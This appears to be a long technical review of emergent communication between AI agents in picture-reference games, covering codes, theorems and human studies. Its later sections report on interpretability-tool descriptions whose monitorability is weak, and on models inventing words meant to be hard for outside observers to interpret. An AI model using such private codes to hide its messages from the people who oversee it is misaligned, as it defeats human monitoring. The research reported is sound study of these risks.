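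Using a set of targets also makes picture-specific codes harder to use, even when both agents see the same pictures. If the targets are ten triangles, for example, a message based on the details of one picture won't describe the other nine. Mu and Goodman also varied the number of targets. With just one, giving the agents separate pictures made messages more systematic for birds but not for shapes. Larger sets increased topographic similarity in both datasets, whether or not the agents shared pictures.

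Sets don't remove every shortcut. In the shape games, agents easily got stuck at about 83% accuracy by naming colours and ignoring shapes. Colour is a human category, but it doesn't fully describe a target such as a red triangle. The researchers got the agents past this point by making the sender choose some symbols at random, so that it would try more alternatives.

The messages were also only partly compositional. The researchers trained a program to combine messages, such as those for "red" and "triangle", into one for "red triangle", and then tested it on new combinations. In the concept game, the receiver was right 70% of the time with the program's messages and 84% with the sender's own. The sender's message for green triangles used symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle", so a person who had learned those two messages could not have guessed the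 combined one.

### Why different pictures failed in 2018 and altered copies worked in 2021

Giving the sender and receiver two different photographs of a beaver did not prevent them from succeeding on noise, while giving them two copies of the same photograph did. This looks odd, but the experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Different-image game, 2018 | Altered copies, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
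| What the sender saw | Target and distractor | Target only |
| Number of candidates | 2 | 128 |
| Vision network | Fixed, trained on labels | Learned from scratch in the game |
| Learning method | REINFORCE | Gumbel-Softmax |
| Form of the noise | Random vectors, after the vision network | Random pixels, before the vision network |
| Success on noise | 87% (chance 50%) | 0.8% (chance 0.8%) |

The sender's view of the distractor probably mattered in the 2018 study because it allowed the relative codes described earlier. When the agents see different photographs, they can't rely on comparing accidental details, but they can still compare the target and distractor on a feature that members of a category share, such as one on which beavers tend to score higher than bayonets. In the noise test, both agents see the same random vectors, which restores the shared detail that training had removed.

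The agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni trained also had little need for precise concepts, because with only one distractor, any property that separates two random categories most of the time earns a good reward. The sender in the 2021 game had to convey much more information about the target because there were 127 distractors and it could not see them.

Some of the additional experiments by Dessì and colleagues bear on these explanations but don't settle the matter. The researchers trained agents on altered copies with only one distractor, then tested them with 127. These agents also failed on noise, scoring 0.9%, so training with many distractors doesn't seem necessary for that failure. But they found the right photograph only 7.3% of the time, and such a weak code might fail on noise for other reasons.

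When researchers retested the 2017 sender design with 127 distractors and a vision network trained on labels, it stayed at chance on pixel noise without augmentation and scored 3.6% with it. Augmentation slightly increased success on noise in this test, so it can't fully explain the difference between 2018 and 2021. No experiment changes the rows of the table one at a time. Running both noise tests on the 2021 agents would be an easy start, because it would show how much depends on where the random numbers enter.

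### What different views cost

In most of these experiments, accuracy fell when the agents' views of the target had less in common. Dessì and colleagues' agents, each with its own vision network, lost about 10 points on known categories and 19 on new ones when they were given altered copies of the images. In Mihai and Hare's 2021 experiments, the network that learned during the game lost 22 points.

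Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the agents can no longer use details that did identify the picture. How much it matters depends on whether the agents will receive identical images in use. A code that scores 91% on identical files but 1.9% on altered copies would be useless to two robots looking at the same street, since they would never get identical images, but the fingerprint is the better code for agents that exchange exact files.

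The agents' lower accuracy on sets of birds seems to reflect a hard task more than a poor code. When Mu and Goodman trained a receiver on human captions of the birds instead of a sender's messages, it classified 79% of pictures correctly for familiar species and 71% for new ones, while the agents in the concept game reached 88% and 73%. The captions were at a disadvantage, however, because they came from a single photograph of the species.

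### Who decides what stays the same

The main objection to all these methods is that the experimenter has put the human concepts into the game. If the program pairs two photographs because someone labelled both "beaver", "beaver" is the property they reliably share, and the reward favours a symbol for it. The agents still have to learn what the pictures have in common, which isn't trivial, but the labels determine that beavers belong together. Dessì and colleagues raise a practical version of this objection, calling the different-image game "severely limited by the requirement of manual category annotation".

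Augmentation needs no labels, but it also involves judgement, because someone has to decide that cropping, recolouring and blurring leave the important content intact. That assumption is reasonable for telling dogs from chairs, but not for telling a red traffic light from a green one. Each method favours some human concepts over others. Strong recolouring discourages agents from naming colours, although "red thing" is as human a category as "dog", and moving the objects discourages them from naming locations.

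Augmentation still involves far less judgement than ImageNet's labels, because it applies a few general rules to all the photographs, while labelling required a decision about each one. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues point out that animals also have to recognize objects from different positions and in different light, and that a bee needs to identify a flower by its colour at both dawn and dusk. Two agents with cameras in different places would get such variation without anyone designing it, and which properties stayed the same would depend on the world around them. They might then develop symbols for dogs, but also for any patch of background that both cameras could see.

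## Choosing the target versus reconstructing it

A designer chooses the receiver's task as well as what each player sees. In most of the games so far, the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates, a task called discrimination. In the main alternative, reconstruction, the receiver gets no candidates and has to produce an estimate of the target from the message alone.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the agents did. Let $x$ be the target and $S(x)$ the sender's message. In discrimination, the receiver $R$ gives each of $K$ candidates a probability, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the target's position $t$:

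$$\ell_{\text{disc}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log R(t\mid S(x),x_1,\dots,x_K)\right].$$

In reconstruction, the loss is the squared distance between the receiver's estimate and the target. For pictures, this is the sum of the squared differences over all the pixel values:

$$\ell_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert R(S(x))-x\rVert^2\right].$$

The reconstruction loss penalizes a nearly right estimate less than one that is far off. The discrimination loss doesn't measure the distance between pictures, so it penalizes choosing a near-copy of the target as much as choosing a completely different picture.

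Some researchers also use "reconstruction" for tasks where the receiver assigns a probability to every possible input. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a kind of discrimination because, as in other discrimination tasks, the loss doesn't involve distance. The paper compares reconstruction and discrimination mathematically by analyzing the best possible codes for each.

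### Semantic consistency

When there are fewer messages than pictures, some pictures have to share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than two random inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \mid S(x_1)=S(x_2)\right]<\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\right].$$

Their formal definition uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It requires the variance among inputs that share a message, averaged over messages, to be smaller than the variance of all inputs:

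$$\sum_m P(m)\,\operatorname{Var}[X\mid S(X)=m]<\operatorname{Var}[X].$$

If all messages are equally common, the two conditions match exactly. Otherwise they can differ slightly, because random pairs with the same message come disproportionately from the common messages.

The first theorem concerns reconstruction. If the receiver can learn any mapping from messages to estimates, and at least one code available to the sender is semantically consistent, then every optimal code is semantically consistent.

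When a message covers several inputs, the receiver can give only one estimate for all of them, and the estimate with the smallest average squared error is their mean. The remaining error is their variance, so the sender does best by giving the same message to inputs that are close together. K-means, a standard clustering method, minimizes the same error.

For discrimination, Ben Zion and colleagues proved that no such guarantee exists. Even with an unrestricted receiver and a consistent code available, some games have optimal codes that are not consistent. The best receiver is the one from the earlier ceiling calculation, which guesses among the candidates that share the target's message. With one distractor, drawn independently of the target, the loss is then proportional to

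$$\sum_m P(m)^2.$$

This formula depends only on the share of inputs that each message covers, so any code that uses all its messages equally often is optimal, even if it assigns inputs to them at random. The same holds with more distractors.

### Four points on a line

An original example with four numbers shows the difference. The inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally common, and the sender can send one of two messages. In discrimination, the receiver chooses between the target and one distractor, which may equal the target. In reconstruction, the receiver can answer with any number.

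| Code | Inputs for message A | Inputs for message B | Discrimination loss | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | −2, −1 | 1, 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Alternating | −2, 1 | −1, 2 | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Mirror | −2, 2 | −1, 1 | 0.35 | 2.50 |
| Uneven | −2 | −1, 1, 2 | 0.43 | 1.17 |

The first three codes each win 75% of discrimination rounds. The neighbours code is far better for reconstruction, with estimates of −1.5 and 1.5. The mirror code is useless for reconstruction, because the best estimate is 0 whichever message arrives, the same as with no message. The uneven code is worse than the mirror code at discrimination but much better at reconstruction.

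The variance of all four numbers is 2.5, so only the mirror code is not semantically consistent. The alternating code is consistent, at 2.25, although it groups numbers that are three apart. Semantic consistency is therefore a weak requirement. On a finite set of inputs, even random groupings meet it on average, so an experiment has to compare a trained code with shuffled messages.

### When messages are similar but not identical

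Semantic consistency ignores how messages relate to each other. A code could use "AAB" for dogs, "AAC" for lorries and "DEF" for wolves and still be consistent. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which also covers pairs of similar messages. For every distance $\varepsilon$ up to a threshold $\varepsilon_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \mid \lVert S(x_1)-S(x_2)\rVert\le\varepsilon\right]<\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\right].$$

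The threshold must be at least the smallest distance between two different messages. Topographic similarity also compares distances, but it uses every pair of inputs, so it is lower when similar inputs get very different messages. Spatial meaningfulness allows such differences, much as people can describe the same picture in quite different words.

The second pair of theorems assumes a fixed receiver that meets two conditions, and applies to any sender that is optimal for that receiver. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the inputs.

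- *Simplicity*: the receiver's output changes by at most $\frac{\sqrt2-1}{2\varepsilon_0}\sigma$ per unit of distance between messages.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the loss on every single input is at most a quarter of the average loss from the best constant answer.

These conditions make every such sender spatially meaningful in reconstruction. The first condition ensures that two messages within $\varepsilon_0$ of each other lead to estimates at most $0.21\sigma$ apart. The second ensures that each estimate is within $0.5\sigma$ of its target. The two targets are therefore at most $0.5\sigma+0.21\sigma+0.5\sigma=1.21\sigma$ apart, which is less than the typical (root-mean-square) distance of $1.41\sigma$ between random inputs.

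The theorem's conditions can all hold only if some messages are more than twice $\varepsilon_0$ apart, because otherwise no two inputs could be further apart than a typical random pair. If distance is the number of positions in which two messages differ, the theorem cannot apply to messages of one or two symbols.

For discrimination, the researchers give a counterexample using the numbers from −6 to 6, except 0. Message 1 covers 1 and −1, message 2 covers 2 and −2, and so on. The receiver meets both conditions and the sender is optimal, but the code isn't even semantically consistent. But the simplicity condition means little here because the receiver's output is a probability. Multiplying all the inputs by ten would make the condition easier to meet without changing the game.

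### Experiments with digits and shapes

Ben Zion and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Shapes, computer-generated pictures of single objects that vary in shape, colour, position, size and rotation. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, so 10,000 different messages were possible. Agents trained on discrimination had to tell the target from 40 distractors.

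The researchers first trained an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from that list. They then froze its two halves and used them in the agents, so even the discrimination agents processed pictures using features learned by reconstruction.

After training, all agents had to find the target among 41 candidates. For reconstruction agents, the researchers counted the candidate closest to the receiver's estimate as the receiver's choice. They also measured the variance among pictures that shared a message, calculating it from the autoencoder's lists of numbers instead of raw pixels. On MNIST they added a supervised version of discrimination, in which no distractor shows the same digit as the target.

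| Images | Training task | Different messages | Accuracy | Variance within messages | Same, shuffled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 252 | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST | Discrimination | 402 | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| MNIST | Supervised discrimination | 287 | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

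As the theory predicts, reconstruction produced much more consistent codes. The comparison with shuffled messages is needed because using many messages lowers the variance by itself. On MNIST, the reconstruction agents used 2,524 messages for 5,440 test pictures, and a picture that shares its message with no other adds no variance. Relative to shuffled messages, reconstruction still reduced variance about twice as much as ordinary discrimination did. These results are averages of only five runs on Shapes and three on MNIST.

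On Shapes, the discrimination agents found the target almost twice as often as the reconstruction agents, but they used the same message for pictures that had much less in common.

#### Where practice departs from theory

In theory, discrimination rewards agents for using as many messages as possible and using them equally often. In practice, the discrimination agents used fewer messages than the reconstruction agents, and less than a sixth as many on MNIST. Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain this gap. Their theorems describe the best possible codes, while real agents have limited networks and imperfect training.

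The discrimination codes were also more consistent than they had to be, with 18% and 31% less variance than shuffled messages. Under the theorem, an optimal code can be arbitrary, but training won't necessarily find an arbitrary one. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest one reason it might not. If two similar pictures have different messages, a typical receiver has to give them very different lists of numbers, which a limited network may be unable to do.

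The evidence on compositionality is mixed. Topographic similarity was much higher for reconstruction than for discrimination on Shapes (0.34 against 0.09) but nearly the same on MNIST (0.37 against 0.36). Discrimination scored higher on two other measures of whether individual symbols or positions track colour or shape, although these scores varied a lot between runs.

A direct test of spatial meaningfulness was inconclusive. The researchers split the ten symbols into five pairs and let each message use only one pair, which grouped similar messages into five clusters. Variance within the clusters was only 3–9% below the shuffled level. Reconstruction did slightly better than discrimination on Shapes and slightly worse on MNIST.

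#### Digits as categories

The researchers also measured the purity of the messages, using the digits as categories. Reconstruction agents scored nearly 100% without ever seeing a digit label, and ordinary discrimination agents scored much lower. Some of that difference comes from the number of messages. With 2,524 messages for 5,440 pictures, purity can't fall below 46%, because each message has at least one picture of its most common digit. With 402 messages, the minimum is only 7%.

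Purity rose furthest above the shuffled level in supervised discrimination. The theory explains this too. With one distractor and equally common labels $y$, an optimal sender minimizes

$$\sum_m P(m)^2-\sum_m\sum_y P(m,y)^2.$$

The first term rewards using messages equally often, as before. The second rewards using each message only for pictures that share a label. Ten messages, one per digit, would be enough to win every round, since the receiver never has to tell two 7s apart. If every distractor had the *same* label as the target, the sender would instead do better to spread each label over many messages.

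Of the three MNIST tasks, supervised discrimination increased purity the most but reduced variance the least. A code can follow human categories closely without grouping the pictures that are most alike by the autoencoder's measure.

### Similar pixels and similar concepts

The theorems assume that distance between inputs measures similarity in meaning, as Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge. To see why this matters, suppose the four numbers in the earlier example are the brightness of four pictures: a dog at −2, a lorry at −1, another dog at 1 and another lorry at 2. The neighbours code, which is the best for reconstruction, now means "dark" and "bright". The alternating code means "dog" and "lorry", and its reconstruction loss is nine times as high. Reconstruction therefore favours the brightness code over the object code, although both are equally good for discrimination.

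Real pictures have many more dimensions, but the same problem can arise. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) separated small photographs into patterns that account for different amounts of the variance in pixel values, then trained networks to classify the photographs from only some of those patterns. Networks that received the most variable patterns, which accounted for 90% of the variance, classified 45% of photographs correctly. Networks that received only the least variable patterns, which accounted for 20% of the variance, reached 55%. Training a sender on squared pixel error rewards it for using its few messages to describe the most variable patterns, although the least variable ones are more useful for recognizing objects.

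Balestriero and LeCun also found that reconstruction and classification fit together much better for images without a background, and worse for detailed photographs with many classes. This may help explain the high purity on MNIST, whose images contain only a digit. Purity was much less impressive on Shapes, where reconstruction agents scored 57% and discrimination agents 50%, even when the researchers credited each message with whichever attribute it matched best. The reconstruction agents again had more messages.

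One remedy for raw images, suggested by Ben Zion and colleagues, is to measure distance between pretrained features instead of pixels. If images of two dogs have similar features, reconstruction will favour giving them the same message. But the concept of a dog would again come from the pretraining.

### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

In an image game, the symbols have no meaning before training, so a message can be uninformative but not false. If the messages were in English, a sender could write "cat" for every dog and the receiver could always draw a dog in response. The reconstruction could be perfect, but the messages would mislead anyone else.

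This became a practical question when *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders. The target is an activation, a long list of numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. A second model, the sender, describes the activation in English, and a third, the receiver, tries to rebuild it from that description. The loss is the squared error defined above.

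Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep it readable, they first train the sender on summaries of ordinary text and then penalize it for straying too far from that style. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can be wrong about details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions.

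In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) analyses a mismatch between the reference game used to train these autoencoders and the one people play when they read the descriptions. Training is a generative game, in which the receiver reconstructs the target activation and the loss involves no other candidate. Readers play a discriminative game, because they want to know which of several possible statements about the activation is true, but training never required the sender to rule out false ones.

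Denamganaï tested one publicly released autoencoder. In place of a human reader, he used its receiver to turn each candidate description into an activation, then checked which came closest to the real one. The original description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. He then compared it with copies in which another model had changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, against 50% for guessing (standard error 6.7 points over 35 conversations).

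The descriptions therefore identified the activation almost perfectly but gave little help in telling a true claim from a false one. Changing one word rotated the rebuilt activation by only 1.6 degrees, when the rebuilt activation was already 22 degrees from the real one. Squared error gives little weight to a small detail, even one that matters a great deal to a reader.

Denamganaï's test assumes that the original description is true. These descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would make the result look worse than it should. On the other hand, the stand-in reader could compare each claim with the real activation, which a person cannot do. The test covered only claims about the contents of a conversation, not claims about what a model plans or intends.

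Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction on conceptual grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that its claims are correct. Better reconstruction may not solve this problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that claims the original text contradicted or didn't support became more common as reconstruction improved.

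## Whether people can understand the messages

A message can be readable English and identify its target but still mislead the person who reads it, as the autoencoders' descriptions did. There are therefore three separate questions about understanding: whether a symbol correlates with a category that people name, whether a person can use it to pick the right picture, and whether the person and the agent mean the same thing by it.

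The answers differ for the invented brightness code from earlier, in which A stood for dark pictures. A correlates with animals, and if an experimenter translated it as "animal", a person would usually pick the right picture. But if the candidates were a dog in sunlight and a lorry at night, the sender would use A for the lorry and the person would pick the dog.

### Teaching the sender object names

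A symbol such as "17" gives a person no clue to its meaning, so Lazaridou and colleagues (2017) gave the sender a second task. Half the time it played the usual two-picture game, and half the time it named the object in a photograph, choosing from 100 labels. Both tasks used the same layer to shorten the picture's vector, and each of the 100 symbols corresponded to one label. The researchers hoped that a sender that had learned to label dogs as "dog" would use the corresponding symbol for dogs in the game.

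The agents still won nearly every round. The sender used 88 symbols, up from 38 in the same design without labelling, and purity rose from 41% to 70%. Some of that rise comes from the larger number of symbols, but the margin between purity and its value for shuffled symbols also grew, from 23 to 37 percentage points.

In 632 test pairs, the target belonged to one of the 100 labelled classes. The sender used exactly the right label in 47% of them, compared with 1% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that its symbols correlate with the labels, but in the other 53% the sender used a different symbol even though it had learned the correct name, and the receiver still found the target. Some of those symbols may have been near misses, such as the label of a similar animal, but the reward didn't depend on the symbol being close to the right label.

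### The survey of human receivers

To test the messages on people, Lazaridou and colleagues retrained the agents with the same labelling task, but played the game with regions cut from photographs of ordinary scenes. For each symbol, they took up to three pairs of pictures from rounds in which the receiver had chosen correctly, for a total of 298 pairs. Participants in an online survey saw the two pictures and the label for the sender's symbol, and chose the picture that seemed more related to the word. Each pair got ten ratings.

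People chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To see how much the words helped, suppose that a person either understands a word and chooses correctly, or doesn't and guesses among the $K$ candidates. An accuracy of $A$ then corresponds to understanding a share

$$k=\frac{A-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

of the words. For this survey, $k$ is 36%. Real understanding comes in degrees, so this is only a rough way to compare tests with different numbers of candidates.

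Only 25 of the 298 pairs had pictures that other people had described using any of the 100 words, so in most rounds the sender had no accurate name for what was in the picture. It used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants chose the sea. It used "fence" for a patch of land, and eight out of ten chose correctly.

Lazaridou and colleagues find these cases encouraging and compare them to metonymy, in which people name a thing by something associated with it. Participants could act on the words, but they and the sender may have connected "dolphin" with the sea in different ways. Participants know that dolphins live there. The sender learned the label from photographs of dolphins, which tend to contain a lot of blue water, so it may be using the symbol for the water. A test could pair a picture of an empty sea with one of a toy dolphin on a carpet. A person who reads "dolphin"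 would choose the toy, while a sender that responds to water would use the symbol for the sea.

The words also came from the labelling task, not the game. The survey didn't compare this sender with one trained only to label pictures, which might also call the sea "dolphin" because that could be the closest of its 100 labels. The 68% result therefore shows that people can often use a labeller's best guess, but not that playing the game made the words easier to understand.

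### Starting from a human language

Later researchers gave the sender a whole language before the game began. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used 10,000 cartoon-like scenes with English captions, many of them about two children called Mike and Jenny. The sender saw a target and a distractor and wrote a message. The researchers then tested each kind of sender with the receiver it had trained with and with people, collecting 400 human judgements per sender. These are the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would win half the rounds:

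| How the sender learned | Agent receiver | People |
|---|---|---|
| Game only, starting from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward from the game | 82% | 62% |
| Captions and game at the same time | 94% | 71% |
| Reward used only to choose among ready-made captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, with a model of how a listener would choose | 83% | 86% |

The 50% result shows that people couldn't guess what the messages meant in the code that worked best between agents. They had no opportunity to learn the code, so the result doesn't show whether they could have learned it.

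The third row is more worrying. At first, people could pick the right picture from the sender's captions 78% of the time. Rewarding the sender for success with its partner raised the partner's score by five points but lowered people's by 16. This movement away from human usage is called language drift, and Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of it.

In structural drift, the messages stop being grammatical. One sender produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift, the sentences stay fluent but words change meaning, as when a sender used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the message is fluent and true, but the receiver gets more information from it than a person would.

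To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a sender choose only among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was good English and fitted the target. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed which one was the target, but the receiver picked correctly. The researchers suggest that for these two agents the sentence might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target's pixels were darker.

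A true English sentence can therefore serve as an arbitrary symbol. If the sender has five true captions to choose from, its choice can carry information that is not in any of them, as the choice between A and B did in the games without words. This seemed to happen more when the agents could adapt to each other more. When only the part of the sender that chose the caption learned from the game, the agent receiver scored 88% and people scored 92%. When both agents' vision networks also learned, the receiver scored 96% and people scored 88%.

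### Limiting the drift

The sender in the last row of the table did best with people. It writes a message in three steps:

1. A captioning model, which the game cannot change, proposes 20 captions for the target.
2. The sender estimates, for each caption $s$, the probability that a listener who sees both pictures $u$ would choose the target $t$.
3. It multiplies this by the captioning model's probability for the caption, and favours captions with a high product:

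$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\,p(s\mid u).$$

The first factor favours captions that rule out the distractor, and the second limits the sender to things people would write about the picture. The game can change which captions the sender chooses, but not the language the captioning model writes them in.

Another remedy is to stop the receiver from adapting, but this doesn't reliably help. With a receiver that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed, people's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for one version of the fine-tuned sender, but fell slightly, from 71% to 68%, for the sender that learned captions and the game together.

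More recent work shows that training between models can make messages better for people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) started with Gemma 3, a model already trained on text and images. The same four pictures were repeatedly the targets, so a sender could refer back to earlier descriptions. The sender produced four descriptions of each target, and a simulated receiver responded to each description. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over longer or unsuccessful ones.

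When the trained sender played with people on new photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. The pattern was similar for tangrams, abstract figures made from geometric pieces. People also responded faster to this sender than to models without the training. Rewarding success alone produced accurate messages that didn't get shorter, and rewarding brevity alone produced messages that a simulated receiver could hardly use.

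The method probably avoided drift because only the sender learned during the simulated games. The receiver had learned from human descriptions beforehand and did not change, so the two could not develop a private meaning for "Mike has a hat". A penalty on long messages also leaves less room for odd additions. The human receivers had an advantage over those in the 2020 study because they saw the correct picture after every guess and could learn how the sender used its words.

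*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes a method that ties the sender's reward more closely to human behavior. A simulated listener learns to predict where people look as they hear a description, and the reward depends on these predictions.

Without such training, fluent models can still be poor partners in a long game. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports a picture-matching experiment that paired people and the model GPT-5.2 in every combination of describer and matcher. Pairs in which the model described the pictures began about as accurately as pairs of people, so a single-round test would not have revealed the problem. Over the rounds, their accuracy fell steeply if the matcher was a person, but only gradually if it was another copy of the model.

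### Words that vision-language models invent

A fluent model can also depart from English when asked to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave four existing models written instructions and no further training. The sender and receiver saw the same ten pictures (photographs, flags or computer-generated arrangements of objects), and the sender described one. In one condition, the sender used ordinary English. In the others, the instructions required it to first invent a small vocabulary that was either concise or hard for an uninformed observer to interpret.

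The strongest sender was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When it could use plenty of words, it and a second copy of itself won 95–100% of rounds in ordinary English. When messages had to be very short, the invented vocabulary could do better. On flags, invented descriptions of about ten characters won 89% of rounds, compared with 79% for English of the same length.

Fifteen people then played as receivers with flags that a program had made up. Neither they nor the models in the comparison had seen the invented vocabulary before. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

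| GPT-4o's descriptions | People | GPT-4o as receiver | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 85% | 97% | 80% |
| Concise invented words | 43% | 71% | 47% |
| Words meant to be hard to interpret | 31% | 53% | 33% |

People understood about 37% of the concise descriptions by the rough formula above, almost the same as in the 2017 survey. This may be because many of the words have English parts. Models in the study described photographs with words such as "Surfdog" and "Snowswoop", which a person can partly work out, though this isn't possible with others, such as "blorple". As in 2017, people's understanding came largely from human language that the sender had learned before the game.

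The drop from 85% to 43% overstates the effect of inventing words, because the English descriptions had up to five words and the concise invented ones had only one. In a separate test on flags, GPT-4o's accuracy in English fell from 94% with five words to 78% with one. Under the one-word limit, it also made up words for nearly half of the flags without being asked to. A fair comparison would require testing people on single English words.

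Carmeli and colleagues conclude that the models interpret their invented language more easily than people do. GPT-4o was also better than people at reading English, so some of its advantage is general skill. But its lead over people was 12 points for English and 28 for concise invented words, which suggests that it has an additional advantage in interpreting words invented by another copy of itself. Two of the other models scored 48% and 47% on the concise words, close to the human result, so the advantage doesn't seem to be common to all models.

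People might do much better with a dictionary. The models defined their words in English, and with the sender's definitions, GPT-4o as receiver identified 98% of flags even from the descriptions meant to be hard to interpret. The study didn't give people these definitions. A network trained from scratch can't provide such definitions, because it has no other language in which to define its symbols.

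### People and models building a vocabulary together

People are more likely to understand a code if they help make it. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played in pairs and 15 played with the language model Llama 3. The 27 possible targets varied in shape (three options), colour (three options) and amount (one to three). Everyone first learned random made-up words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for 15 of the targets. Partners then took turns naming a target for the other to find among four candidates, and could change the words as they played.

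The words were much harder to learn for people than for the model, which had the whole list in its prompt. After training, people could reproduce only 10% of the words exactly. Pairs of people nevertheless improved from 52% success in the first round of the game to 80% in the fourth. People who played with the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By the rough formula, that is equivalent to understanding about 55% of the words.

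The mixed pairs' languages resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs. Two models often used the same word for several targets. On average, they had different words for only 62% of the targets, compared with 84% for people. They also used longer words. These differences shrank when a model played with a person, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues take as a sign that the model adapted more than the person did. Nine of the 15 participants believed they were playing with another human.

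This is good evidence that a person and a model can agree on names, but weaker evidence that they can agree on concepts, because the model received attribute lists, such as "shape 2, orange, amount 1", instead of pictures.

The reported measures also don't show directly whether both partners would use the same word for the same target. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence that the partners had agreed on the word. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, where pairs of GPT-5 agents described tangrams to each other. The agents won 95% of rounds, and nearly all their messages contained vocabulary that their partner also used. The overlap was just as high, at about 98%, when the researchers matched messages about the same piece from agents that had never played together.

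Pairs of people, by contrast, shared distinctive words in about one in five turns, and almost never when the researchers matched people from different pairs. A human pair might settle on "the batman" for a shape, while the agents kept giving long geometric descriptions that any English speaker could follow. The agents' messages were so long that some overlap was almost inevitable, so the test could hardly have detected a private agreement. But their descriptions also did not get much shorter with repetition, which suggests that the agents relied on the English they had already learned.

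### Success with opposite meanings

Two agents can succeed every time while each misreads what the other means. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a very small signalling game that doesn't use pictures. The agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or a green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each light has one correct action, but the agents don't know which. The sender never sees the switch, the receiver never sees the light, and both learn only whether they earned the reward.

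Suppose that red requires "open" and green requires "close". The following code wins every round:

| Sender | Light | Signal | What the partner does | What the sender would do on that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Red | A | Open | Close |
| Agent 1 | Green | B | Close | Open |
| Agent 2 | Red | B | Open | Close |
| Agent 2 | Green | A | Close | Open |

Agent 1 sends A for red, but when it receives A, it takes the action for green. It can't detect the contradiction because it has no information about which action belongs to which light. If it interpreted its partner's A as red, it would wrongly infer that red requires "close".

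The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents. All learned to coordinate, with an average reward of 1.00, but the sender would have acted as its partner did in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the pairs, the sender would almost always have acted as its partner did, and in another 40% it almost never would have. When a third agent joined, average reward settled at 0.80 even after 10,000 more rounds, because the pairs whose agents gave messages opposite meanings could not adapt to the newcomer.

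Groups of three that all played with one another from the start reached 0.99, and the sender's reading matched the receiver's in 98% of rounds. A short original argument explains why a third agent makes such a difference. Let $s_i$ be the code that agent $i$ uses when it sends, and $r_i$ the code by which it reads signals. Agent $j$ understands agent $i$ if $r_j=s_i$. Two agents need only

$$r_2=s_1 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1=s_2,$$

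which leaves $s_1$ and $s_2$ free to differ. With three agents, agent 3 has to read both of the others with one code, so $s_1=r_3=s_2$. The same holds for every other pair of senders, so all three must send and read alike. If two of the three never play together, this no longer follows, and in the experiment such groups developed opposite meanings too.

Kondylidis and colleagues chose separate rooms as an extreme model of agents that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines, but no people took part. In an image game, the receiver can see the candidates, and a person who learns the correct answer after each round would notice many mismatches. But in most image games one network always sends and the other always receives, so nobody can check whether the sender would interpret its own symbols as the receiver does.

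A game in which two people and one agent all take turns in both roles would be a stronger test of shared meaning than the human studies so far. It would still need pictures for which the human category and the likely shortcut would lead to different messages. For the brightness code, a picture of a lorry at night would work.
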